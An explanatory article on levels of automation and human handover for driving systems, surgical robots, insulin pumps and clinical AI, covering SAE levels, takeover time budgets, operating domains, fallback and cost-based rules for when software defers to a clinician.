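# Levels of autonomy and human handover for AI in physical and medical settings

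## What it means for a machine to act alone and to hand over

A machine's autonomy is the share of sensing, deciding and acting that it performs without a person's approval or intervention. Machines with some autonomy now drive cars, move surgical instruments, set drug doses and read medical scans, but most still rely on a person at some point. A car that steers itself along a motorway may need its driver to take over when the lane markings disappear. A program that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) may leave the doubtful ones to a radiologist. A handover occurs when control or a decision passes between the machine and a person. Nurses also hand over at the end of a shift, when one tells the next which patients need watching.

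The safety of such a system depends on how well it drives or diagnoses, whether someone is ready to take over when it reaches its limit, and what it does if no one is.

### The control loop and the person's place in it

Engineers describe the work of these machines as a loop. Sensors measure the state of the world, a program chooses an action, a motor or valve carries it out, and the sensors measure the result. For example, a thermostat reads 18 degrees, compares that with its setting of 20 and switches on the boiler. An automatic insulin pump follows the same loop, using a glucose reading to choose a dose of insulin.

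Koen Cobbaert's diagram in *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter on medical devices from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, shows three positions for the user. Under direct control, the device performs a task and then waits for the user to act, so the human is in the loop. Under supervisory control, the device senses, decides and acts by itself while the user watches and can intervene, so the human is on the loop. Under what Cobbaert labels "no control", the device works the same way but the user cannot intervene in time. One device can combine these arrangements. For example, a pump might adjust the background dose by itself but wait for the wearer to confirm the pre-meal dose.

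A person is on the loop, rather than outside it, only if she has time to intervene. A surgeon may sit beside a robot with her thumb on the stop button, but if the instrument can do harm in a tenth of a second, she can't press the button in time to prevent it. The risk is greater when the supervisor is far away, because of network delays, according to Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*. It can still be right to leave the person out of the loop. RAPS gives the example of a robot for eye surgery, where real-time human control may be more dangerous because the user has a limited view of the situation. People then supervise through continuous oversight and by reviewing results afterwards, for single patients or for groups.

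A person can be outside the loop but still on call. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page, says a vehicle drives itself when no one controls it or needs to monitor it. That description should fit cars whose driver must still take the wheel when an alarm sounds. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the levels of driving automation, distinguishes monitoring from being receptive. For example, a person can be receptive to a fire alarm without monitoring it. A driver using ordinary adaptive cruise control has to monitor both the road and the system, while a driver on call only has to be receptive. Vehicles without any driver do not have even that requirement, and regulators have begun to provide for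 them. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving and amended roughly 90 older regulations so that they also apply to vehicles without the usual driver controls.

These positions describe what designers expect a person to do, which may differ from what the person does. SAE International states that a driver who stops watching the road while a driver-assistance feature is on still has the role of driver. Such insufficient checking, called automation complacency, is common enough that readers can learn little from a claim that a human is on the loop until somebody has observed that person.

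*Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the history of "in the loop" and related terms, such as "human in command", and examines the ethical assumptions behind them. *Principles into Practice*, from the Centre for Military Ethics, makes the more practical complaint that people who say "in the loop" often fail to specify which loop they mean. With the insulin pump, for example, the wearer may have no part in the loop that adjusts the dose every few minutes, while a doctor is in a slower loop that changes the pump's settings every few months, so "the pump is autonomous" and "a doctor is in the loop" are both true.

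### Operating domain, fallback and minimal risk condition

An operating domain is the set of conditions for which the makers designed a system. A lift, for example, is designed to carry people up to a stated weight, but not during a fire. For cars, the conditions include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, limits these systems to 130 km/h and to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. For a program that reads scans, the domain might be scans of women over 50 taken on one make of scanner.

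The edge of a domain is often unclear. In one of SAE International's examples, a motorway system needs visible lane lines. It can cross a short stretch of faded paint by following the car ahead or a digital map, but if the stretch is longer, it prompts the driver to take over. The system therefore has to detect when a temporary problem has taken it outside its domain, and it can get this wrong.

Fallback here means what the system does when it cannot continue and no person has taken over. SAE International uses the word more broadly, to include a driver's response. In a power cut, for example, some lifts use a battery to travel to the nearest floor and open their doors. A system that can do a job cannot necessarily stop doing it safely. A car may handle a traffic jam well but have no way to leave the road where there is no hard shoulder. SAE's standard therefore treats driving and fallback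 as separate functions, and a car that can reach safety by itself only in some places still needs a person on call.

A good fallback ends in a minimal risk condition. For the lift, this means standing at a floor with the doors open. For a car, SAE International defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The definition covers a car stopped on the hard shoulder and, in some circumstances, one stopped in its own lane, which is much less safe. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous, and regulators are still revising their wording. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137* (2026) lists a change from "minimal risk" to "mitigated risk" in one table. The proposed wording is more accurate, since stopping lowers the risk but doesn't necessarily minimize it.

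Medicine has no general equivalent of pulling a car onto the hard shoulder. An insulin pump can safely stop delivering for a while if the wearer's glucose is low, but a long pause is dangerous. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through a stitch leaves an open wound. In each case, the designers have to ask how long the device can safely stay stopped.

### Four kinds of handover

An automated driving system hands control to the driver while the vehicle is moving. It sends a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control within a limited time. UNECE calls this a transition demand and requires the system to keep driving while the demand lasts. The driver may have been watching a film and has to take in the traffic again before they can steer effectively.

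A remote worker who answers a question takes over much less. In SAE International's example of remote assistance, a driverless car stops in front of an object that appears too large to drive over. A person in a distant office looks through the car's cameras, identifies an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car does all of the driving throughout. If the remote person steers or brakes, the standard classes it as remote driving instead. The distinction matters in practice because a wrong answer is a different kind of mistake from a wrong turn of the wheel, and only remote driving needs a continuously fast and steady connection.

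A medical handover begins with deferral, in which the system leaves a particular case to a clinician. RAPS notes that makers of medical devices sometimes require a human only for decisions in which the AI is less confident. Nothing is in motion when the clinician takes over the decision, so they can reread the notes, order another scan or ask a colleague. The machine's opinion may come with the case and sway the clinician, an effect that researchers call automation bias.

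When a medical device hands control to a patient or surgeon, the process it was managing continues, as it does in a car. For example, blood glucose keeps falling or a vessel keeps bleeding. As in a clinical referral, the person taking over must judge the state of a body from indirect signs. Some of what the device has done also remains in effect, since insulin already under the skin cannot be withdrawn. The person taking over may be a surgeon at the console, who is trained, awake and watching the operation, or a child who is asleep while wearing a pump.

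### The time budget

The time budget is the time between a request for human action and the moment when that action would come too late. When a smoke alarm sounds, it is the time left before the smoke fills the stairs. A handover can be safe only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

Every term on the left depends on the person, though designers can shorten some with a clearer alarm or a better display. The right-hand side depends on the situation and on how early the system detects the problem.

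Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, about 28 metres a second, and a crashed vehicle is blocking its lane. The system asks the driver to take over seven seconds before the collision point, about 195 metres away. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, used this speed and warning time in a driving simulator; the driver's times here are only an illustration. If she needs one second to notice the alarm, two to understand the scene, one to decide on a lane change and four to complete it, she needs eight seconds in total and hits the wreck. A ten-second warning would leave her two seconds to spare.

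Researchers usually measure a shorter interval, the takeover time, which ends at the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals. In this example, it takes up four seconds of the seven-second budget. The remaining three seconds, called the takeover buffer, are too short for a lane change that takes four, so a quick first response does not prove that the handover was safe. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, points out that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a budget that suits the average driver leaves slower drivers without enough time.

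The inequality will sometimes fail, so the fallback needs time of its own. Under UNECE's rule for lane-keeping systems, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before it begins its stopping manoeuvre. If the system knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never reacts. At a steady 100 km/h, the car travels about 278 metres in those ten seconds. It then needs another 96 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the strongest braking the manoeuvre should normally call for. The demand therefore has to come about 375 metres before the event. The system cannot anticipate a load falling off a lorry, so the rule can only require a demand as soon as the system detects the problem. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop at once.

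A screening programme might promise an answer within ten working days. When its software refers a doubtful mammogram to a radiologist, she needs five minutes to read it, a day to get a colleague's view and two days to have the result sent out. That leaves about seven days for the first term, the time to notice, which here is the time the case waits in a queue. If the software refers 40 cases a day and the department can read 30, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 210 cases, or seven days' reading, after 21 working days. From then on new cases miss the deadline, although the radiologist still needs only five minutes to read each one.

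The driver runs out of time because attention and movement take seconds, while the radiologist runs out because the department has too few readers for its cases. A louder alarm might help the driver but would not help the radiologist. A collision also happens at a definite moment, whereas nobody knows on which day a tumour becomes harder to treat. The programme's ten-day limit is a convention used in place of that unknown date.

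### Measuring right and wrong answers

Having enough time to take over doesn't help a person if the system hands over the wrong cases. Medicine has standard measures for this, which an invented example can illustrate. A program gives each of 1,000 patients a probability of having a disease, and follow-up later shows who had it.

| Probability assigned by the program | Patients | With the disease | Without the disease | Actual share with the disease |
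|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 693 | 1% |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 135 | 10% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 90% | 50 | 38 | 12 | 76% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Suppose the program flags everyone at 40% or above, a total of 150 patients. Of these, 78 have the disease. The other 72 do not, so they are false positives. Among the 850 patients the program does not flag, 22 have the disease, and these are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the program flags, here 78 of 100, or 78%. Specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag, here 828 of 900, or 92%.

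Moving the threshold improves either sensitivity or specificity and worsens the other. If the program flags everyone at 10% or above, sensitivity rises to 93%, but specificity falls to 77% and false positives increase from 72 to 207. The better threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does. The same holds for a car, where a false positive is an unnecessary takeover request and a false negative is a failure to request a takeover when one is needed.

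The chance that a flagged patient is ill depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the program's sensitivity and specificity. With the threshold at 40%, about half of the flagged patients are ill (78 of 150). If only 10 people in the 1,000 had the disease, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 87 patients, and about 8 of them would be ill. Screening programmes work under similar conditions, since most of the people they invite are healthy.

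Calibration is how closely the probabilities a system assigns match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The program in the table is well calibrated in its three lower groups but overconfident in the highest, where it assigned a 90% probability of illness and only 76% were ill. That error changes none of the flags, so it does not affect sensitivity or specificity.

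The accuracy of the program's confidence matters once that confidence determines who sees a doctor. Suppose a hospital lets the program clear the 700 patients in the lowest-risk group, where it estimates that 1% are ill, and sends the other 300 to clinicians. Seven ill people would go home without any human having looked at their scans, and the hospital may have accepted that number in advance. If the true share were 3%, the number would be 21, and the program's output would not show the difference.

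## Scales of autonomy for vehicles, robots and clinical systems

A level of autonomy is a grade on a scale that shows which tasks the machine performs and which remain with the person. Engineers and doctors have developed several scales since the 1970s, and the same number can mean different things on each. For example, a passenger may sleep while a car drives at Level 4, but a surgical robot at Level 4 still works under a doctor's supervision.

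### Ten levels, from undersea arms to general use

The best-known early scale came from research on underwater machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control submersibles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths where the work became too dangerous, and no robot of the time could handle jobs that differed on every dive. It seemed more practical to add a modest computer to a remotely controlled arm and leave the planning to a person.

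The same laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was building an arm of this kind. An operator could program it to unscrew a nut by gripping it, turning it 180 degrees and pulling. If the force on the arm exceeded a set limit, which meant the nut was still on the bolt, the arm turned it again. Once the nut came free, control returned to the operator. The operator could also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick, but the stick and the arm might by then be in different positions, which the engineers had to treat as a special problem.

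Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels, which divide a decision between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave a shortened version that many later writers use. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
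3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and selects for itself whether to inform the person.
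10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. Suppose an insulin pump calculates a dose of four units while its wearer is asleep. At Level 5 the pump delivers nothing until the wearer approves, while at Level 6 it delivers the dose when the veto period ends. Which is safer depends on whether a wrong dose or a missed dose would do more harm. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the person learns after the system acts, which helps in finding errors but comes too late to prevent the first one.

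The list covers one decision at a time, and only decisions that the computer can make. It includes no fallback for a computer that reaches its limit partway through a job, so designers who use the list for a car or a surgical robot have to add one.

### Four functions with separate grades

A single grade also fails to show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree:

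- acquiring information, such as measuring glucose or taking a scan
- analysing it, such as predicting where glucose will be in half an hour
- deciding what to do
- carrying out the decision

An insulin pump shows why it helps to rate each function separately, because a single level of automation could not accurately describe both of its dosing tasks. When the pump adjusts the background dose, a sensor takes the reading, a program predicts the trend and chooses a dose, and a motor delivers it, so automation is high in all four functions. Before a meal, the wearer may have to enter the amount of carbohydrate and approve the dose. Analysis and delivery are still highly automated, but the wearer supplies some of the information and makes the final decision.

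The ten levels mainly describe deciding and acting, so a program that only analyses can have a large influence while staying near the bottom of the list. For example, if software sorts a day's mammograms by suspicion and a tired radiologist reads the last hundred more quickly than the first, the ranking affects who gets a careful reading, even though the software has made no decision about any patient. If the software also hides the scans it classifies as normal, the radiologist can't correct its mistakes on those scans.

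Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers choose how much to automate. Designers first consider the likely effects on people's workload and awareness of the situation, and the risks of complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do. For air traffic control, this reasoning led the researchers to favour high automation of gathering and analysing information, with more caution about automating high-risk decisions. Their premise was that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer who automates a task also has to study the new task that remains.

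Predicting those effects from a level has proved difficult. Kaber, another automation researcher, proposed that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they largely agreed with him about the evidence, and also agreed that researchers should move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real operating environments face. The four functions remain a useful way to describe a system, but a designer can't infer an operator's workload or alertness from the grades.

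### The questions behind the driving levels

SAE International's J3016, which covers cars, is the most widely known scale. Its first edition, in 2014, largely adopted levels that the German Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added a level for full automation. J3016 now defines six levels, from 0 to 5, according to what a feature does while it is on.

A driving feature that continuously controls either steering or speed is at least Level 1, and one that controls both together is at least Level 2. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, is Level 1. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic.

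The next task is watching the road, which the standard calls object and event detection and response. At Levels 1 and 2 the feature does only part of this task, and the driver has to do the rest. For example, the feature may follow the car ahead but fail to recognise a mattress in the lane. A feature that does the whole task, along with the steering and braking, is at least Level 3.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ in how they handle fallback and where they can operate. A Level 3 feature relies, at least sometimes, on a person to take over when it can't continue. A Level 4 feature must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A Level 5 feature must do this too, and it can also drive wherever a typically skilled person could. Even a Level 5 car may have to pull over in a white-out snowstorm, because a human driver would have to stop too.

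Automation levels apply to individual features rather than to whole cars. One car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its owner might use all four on one trip. "A Level 3 car" is shorthand for a car with a Level 3 feature, which may work on only a small part of a trip.

A higher level doesn't always require better technology. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, according to SAE International, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. Driving on open roads in bad weather is much harder, even at Level 3. The standard therefore requires both the level and the operating domain to describe a feature accurately, except at Levels 0 and 5, which have no domain limits.

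SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because driving automation systems follow algorithms and users' commands instead of governing themselves, and because some depend on communication with outside parties. Many writers on surgery and medicine still use the word, and have defined levels of autonomy that resemble the levels for driving.

### Why Level 3 changes the driver's job

Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who has to notice a problem, though the step can look small to the driver because the car steers and brakes at both levels. A Level 2 driver must watch for things the feature has missed and act without waiting for an alarm. A Level 3 system must detect that it has failed or is about to leave its domain, and ask for help early enough for the person to take over. The person no longer has to supervise, and becomes what the standard calls a fallback-ready user.

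Level 3 relieves the driver of continuous work but leaves an occasional task that may be harder. A Level 2 driver who is supervising properly already knows that a lorry is alongside, while a Level 3 user may have to find this out after a request to take over. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, which gives the user some time to check.

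The user should sometimes take over without a request from the system, for example if they feel the car pull to one side after a tyre bursts. The standard doesn't expect the user to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror, because this doesn't affect the system's driving. So a Level 3 user may look away from the road but has to stay awake, sit in the driver's seat and be able to drive. A user who falls asleep is still classed as the fallback-ready user, although they are no longer ready to take over.

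If that user never responds, some cars stop in their lane and turn on the hazard lights. The standard calls this a failure mitigation strategy and treats it as a vehicle function that is not part of the levels. Other Level 3 systems can reach the hard shoulder on their own when a clear one is available. They remain at Level 3 because a Level 4 feature must be able to provide the fallback whenever it is needed.

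A Level 4 motorway feature may also alert the person in the driver's seat as the exit approaches. The alert might sound the same as a Level 3 request, but the passenger needs to take over only to continue the trip. If the passenger is asleep, the car stops safely by itself. The standard gives the two alerts different names for this reason, and a driver who uses both kinds of car would need to know which one she was in.

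Levels 3 and 4 also have different rules for returning control to the user. A Level 3 system must hand over as soon as the user asks, because the user may have felt a fault that the system does not monitor. A Level 4 system may delay the handover. SAE International gives the example of cars travelling at high speed in a closely spaced convoy, where a human driver may be unable to keep the distance safely. The system can move the car out of the convoy before letting the person drive.

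### Remote help in the 2021 edition

SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists two main changes in that year's edition: a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4, and terms for remote support. The remote support terms were needed because a car with an empty driver's seat may still depend on help from a person in an office.

In remote assistance, as in the earlier example of an empty bag in the road, a distant person advises a car that continues to drive itself. That person may suggest a new path around unexpected roadworks or change the car's immediate goal. Choosing the destination or departure time counts as dispatching, even if the same person does both jobs.

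Watching the road can count as remote driving, as can steering or braking, even from a very short distance. Someone who sits in the back seat and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks is a remote driver if she has to watch for obstacles and release the button when one appears. A police officer who tells a car over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign is not driving it, because the officer only supplies a condition for the system to take into account.

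The 2021 edition also allows for a remote fallback-ready user, who drives the vehicle from a distance when requested. Earlier editions placed vehicles designed to run without a driver only at Levels 4 and 5, but under the new definition such a vehicle can be Level 3. A car with an empty driver's seat can be Level 4 if it can always stop safely by itself and its remote staff only advise it, but it is Level 3 if it sometimes needs one of them to provide the fallback.

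SAE International's April 2021 version of these definitions appears to be the latest. A standards retailer still listed it as current in March 2026.

### Levels for surgical robots

Yang, Cambias, Cleary and colleagues (2017), in *Medical Robotics*, proposed a scale for medical robots whose upper levels have the same names as those for driving. It also runs from 0 to 5, but it grades the robot's part in planning and performing a procedure:

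- At Level 0, no autonomy, the robot follows the surgeon's movements.
- At Level 1, robot assistance, it gives some mechanical guidance while the surgeon keeps continuous control. It might, for instance, resist when the surgeon moves a tool towards a protected area.
- At Level 2, task autonomy, the surgeon starts a specific task and the robot performs it. The surgeon might mark where a row of stitches should go and then watch the robot sew.
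- At Level 3, conditional autonomy, the robot produces a plan, or several, and the surgeon selects or approves one.
- At Level 4, high autonomy, the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision.
- At Level 5, full autonomy, it performs an entire operation without a human.

From Level 1 to Level 2, the surgeon goes from guiding the tool to supervising it, which resembles the driver's change of job. Level 3 concerns who makes the plan. The surgeon approves a plan before the cut, when there is time to examine it, but may also have to intervene during the cut, when there may be very little time. Both this arrangement and a car that calls its driver back are called "conditional", although the surgeon's and driver's tasks have little in common. Experimental surgical robots have been more autonomous than most machines on the market, but hospitals can use only marketed machines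 for routine operations.

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 records from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases and identified 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared from 2015 to 2023. They graded each robot from Level 1 to Level 5 according to its ability to make decisions and take actions. They placed 42 robots (86%) at Level 1, 4 (8%) at Level 2, 3 (6%) at Level 3 and none at a higher level.

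These figures count robot models, not operations. A hospital may use a Level 1 machine every day and a Level 3 machine a few times a year, so the share of operations that involve conditional autonomy could be far from 6%. The researchers also assigned the levels themselves, since the FDA clears a device for stated uses and does not grade its autonomy.

*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio and colleagues, 2021) seems to reach a different result. It places most commercial platforms at Level 0, where the robot makes no decisions on its own. A reader comparing the two papers might conclude that the industry had moved up a level in three years.

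Most of the difference comes from where the scales begin. With a teleoperated robot, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles while the robot's arms copy the movements on a smaller scale. Yang and colleagues place this robot at Level 0 because its output is still the movement the surgeon wants. Attanasio and colleagues also put a robot without decision-making ability at Level 0. Lee and colleagues used a scale that starts at Level 1, robot assistance, so the same robot is Level 1 there. It would also be Level 1 on the ten-level list, where that level means the computer offers no help. The definitions for driving don't count remote control by a person as automation of any level.

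All of these grades are correct, and the robot is the same in each case. Comparing robots over time is sound only if the old and new ones are graded on the same scale, and any claim about a "Level 1 robot" needs to name the scale.

### Levels for clinical software

Clinical software often takes no physical action, so a scale of its autonomy has to describe its part in a judgement. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (2020), in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence*, adapted the driving levels to do this. Their first two levels cover software that presents data or supports a clinician's decision. At Level 3 the software makes the decision, with a clinician as the fallback. At Level 4 it needs no clinician as a fallback but works only for certain groups of patients or conditions, and at Level 5 it works without that limit.

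The patient group defines the limits of a clinical system's use, as the type of road does for a car. For example, software might be valid for reading eye photographs from adults with diabetes but not from children. A car can often detect that it has reached a motorway exit, but the software may receive a child's photograph with nothing to indicate the error. A clinical Level 4 system therefore needs a reliable check on which patients enter it, and reception staff may be the ones who do it.

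The American Medical Association's Current Procedural Terminology, the list of codes US doctors use to describe and bill for their services, sorts the work a machine does into three classes. Assistive software detects clinically relevant data without analysing them or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data and produces a clinically meaningful result. In both classes, a physician must interpret the output and report on it. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time, as an eye-screening system does when it issues a result by itself.

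On a chest scan, assistive software might mark a spot in the lung, and augmentative software might also measure the spot and estimate the chance that it is cancer. Autonomous software would report a finding. Adding the estimate doesn't change who signs the report, but it may change how much the radiologist's own opinion matters, because a probability is harder to ignore than a mark on an image.

The association divides the autonomous class by what a physician must do after the software reaches its conclusion. At Level I, the software offers options for diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must act before anything happens. At Level II, the software starts diagnosis or treatment but alerts the physician, who has an opportunity to override it. At Level III, the software also starts diagnosis or treatment, but a physician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it. These levels are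 close to Levels 5, 6 and 7 on the list from undersea research. Software classed as autonomous can therefore still have a human in the loop, as it does at Level I.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades software by the role it leaves to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper covers AI agents in general, meaning programs that carry out multi-step tasks, but the roles apply easily to medicine. A doctor who signs each repeat prescription that a program prepares is an approver, and one who only monitors the program as it issues them is an observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the program's capability, so designers can keep a very capable program at a lower level by requiring a doctor to approve its work.

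### The scales side by side

The table groups levels that divide the work similarly. "Decides" means choosing what to do in the case or situation at hand.

| Scale | Level or class | Who decides | Who acts | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, as shortened by Parasuraman and colleagues | 1–4 | Person, with or without suggestions | Person | Not specified |
| | 5 | Computer proposes, person approves | Computer | Not specified |
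| | 6 | Computer, unless the person vetoes in time | Computer | Not specified |
| | 7–10 | Computer | Computer | Not specified |
| Driving, SAE International | 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| | 1–2 | Driver, who watches the road | Driver and system (1) or system under supervision (2) | Driver |
| | 3 | System | System | Person on call |
| | 4–5 | System | System | System |
| Surgery, Yang and colleagues | 0–1 | Surgeon | Surgeon, through or with the robot | Surgeon, by implication |
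| | 2 | Surgeon chooses the task | Robot | Surgeon, by implication |
| | 3 | Robot proposes, surgeon selects or approves | Robot | Surgeon, by implication |
| | 4 | Robot, under supervision | Robot | Supervising doctor, by implication |
| | 5 | Robot | Robot | Robot, by implication |
| Clinical software, Bitterman and colleagues | 1–2 | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician |
| | 3 | Software | Software | Clinician |
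| | 4–5 | Software | Software | Software |
| Medical services, American Medical Association | Assistive, augmentative | Physician | Physician | Not specified |
| | Autonomous I | Software concludes, physician chooses whether to proceed | Physician | Not specified |
| | Autonomous II | Software, with an alert and a chance to override | Software starts the process | Not specified |
| | Autonomous III | Software, unless a physician contests it | Software starts the process | Not specified |

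The last column has the most gaps. The driving scale and the clinical scale modelled on it both include fallback as a criterion. In surgery, one can infer from the surgeon's presence that she will step in, but the level doesn't show whether she is at the console with her hands on the controls or across the room. The medical association's classes describe who contests a conclusion, but not what happens if the software can't reach one.

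### Objections to levels

One objection is that a level records what the maker intended rather than what the system can do. SAE International accepts this description. Makers assign the level from their knowledge of the design, and SAE acknowledges in the standard that no practical set of tests could establish it conclusively. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even if it meets a road it can't drive on. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it and takes over when necessary.

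This rule is reasonable for describing a design, since a prototype's level would otherwise depend on how cautiously its owner tested it. But it allows two companies to describe their prototypes as Level 4 when one needs its test driver every ten kilometres and the other every ten thousand. The level would not help a city choose between them. The city would need to know the number of interventions, the conditions in which they happened and what would have happened without them.

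The design claim still matters to the driver because she can't test whether the car will stop safely if she falls asleep, so she has to rely on what the maker says. The level is a poor measure of performance, but it makes clear what the maker promised. If a Level 4 feature fails to do what it should, others can judge its performance against that promise.

Another objection is that a single level hides differences between functions. The insulin pump described earlier decides alone in one task and waits for approval in another. On the road, a slow campus shuttle and a motorway lorry may both have Level 4 features. Makers can reduce the problem by stating a level and domain for each feature, as the driving standard recommends. This doesn't help when a feature performs one function well and another badly. For example, a Level 3 system may drive smoothly but be slow to detect its own failures,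 so its driving and its failure detection would need separate evidence.

A single scale can also make it seem that more automation always means less human control, which some designers dispute. Anti-lock brakes, for example, automatically release and reapply the brakes, which helps the driver keep steering in an emergency stop. The driving scale puts them at Level 0 because they intervene only briefly. Designers who aim only for a higher level could overlook this kind of help, even though it may prevent more injuries than a feature that lets the driver look away.

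The levels also don't set a precise handover time. Level 3 asks only for "several seconds", so a system that gives four seconds and one that gives ten could both qualify. The driver in the earlier example, who needed eight seconds, would take over in time only with the second system. The surgical and clinical levels give no time at all, though a doctor with a week to contest a conclusion has a very different job from one with a minute.

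Defenders of the driving scale reply that these critics are treating a taxonomy as a safety standard. SAE International calls its levels descriptive and says that they impose no requirements. A system that sometimes needs a remote person to provide the fallback is correctly classified as Level 3, but that classification does not show that it is unsafe. SAE also says that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and it forbids fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would make it unclear who is supposed to do what.

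The reply is convincing on the main point. A definition of who has to watch the road is useful even if it leaves out how well anyone watches, and adding crash rates would make it less clear. The reply is weaker on the level numbers. Each step from 0 to 5 gives the machine another task or removes a limit, so readers will treat the numbers as a ranking regardless of the standard's wording. Names such as "driver watches" and "driver on call" would be harder to misread.

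The taxonomy leaves out details that regulators have to supply, such as the ten-second minimum for drivers to respond in the UN's rules for lane-keeping cars. A more informative label for such a car would be "Level 3, on motorways with a central barrier, up to 130 km/h; the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond, after which the car begins to stop." A hospital could ask the makers of a surgical robot or a diagnostic program for a similar label stating which patients the system suits, who must be available and how long that person will have to respond.

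## How a system decides to defer to a human

A system that shares its work with a person needs a rule for choosing which cases to pass on. A mammogram program, for example, needs to refer few enough scans to save the radiologist time, but enough that she can catch its mistakes. Most rules compare the likely harm from the machine's answer with the time a person would spend on the case and the risk that the person would also be wrong.

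### Chow's rule

The oldest of these rules, which C. K. Chow published in a 1957 paper on character recognition, has the machine defer when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from asking. Chow returned to the rule in a 1970 paper, and *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites both papers.

In the simplest version, every error carries a penalty of 1 and every deferral a penalty of c. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and defers in between. With c at 0.2, it has to be more than 80% sure of either answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine doesn't need an exact probability to do this. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision because both are above 80%.

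In medicine the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose that a missed disease costs 100, a false alarm 5 and a referral 2, and that the machine gives a patient a probability p of being ill. The expected costs are:

- 100p if the machine answers "healthy"
- 5(1 − p) if it answers "ill"
- 2 if it refers the patient to a clinician who is never wrong

The machine should refer when both of its own answers would cost more than 2:

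100p > 2, so p > 0.02

5(1 − p) > 2, so p < 0.60

The system therefore clears patients whose estimated probability of disease is below 2%, flags those above 60% and refers the rest to a clinician. It refers a patient at 3%, with an estimated 97% chance of being healthy, because a missed case does so much harm. It flags a patient at 65% without referral, although that classification is much less certain.

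Real clinicians make mistakes. Suppose this one has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, so she misses 15% of ill patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. A referral now costs

2 + 100 × 0.15p + 5 × 0.10(1 − p) = 2.5 + 14.5p

and the two conditions become

100p > 2.5 + 14.5p, so p > 2.5/85.5, or about 0.029

5(1 − p) > 2.5 + 14.5p, so p < 2.5/19.5, or about 0.128

The band has shrunk from 58 percentage points to about 10, with nearly all of the loss at the upper end. The program in the first section gave 100 patients a probability of 40%. If the machine flags them all, the 60 false alarms cost 300. If it refers them all, the total cost is 830, made up of 200 for the referrals, 600 for the clinician's six missed cases and 30 for her six false alarms.

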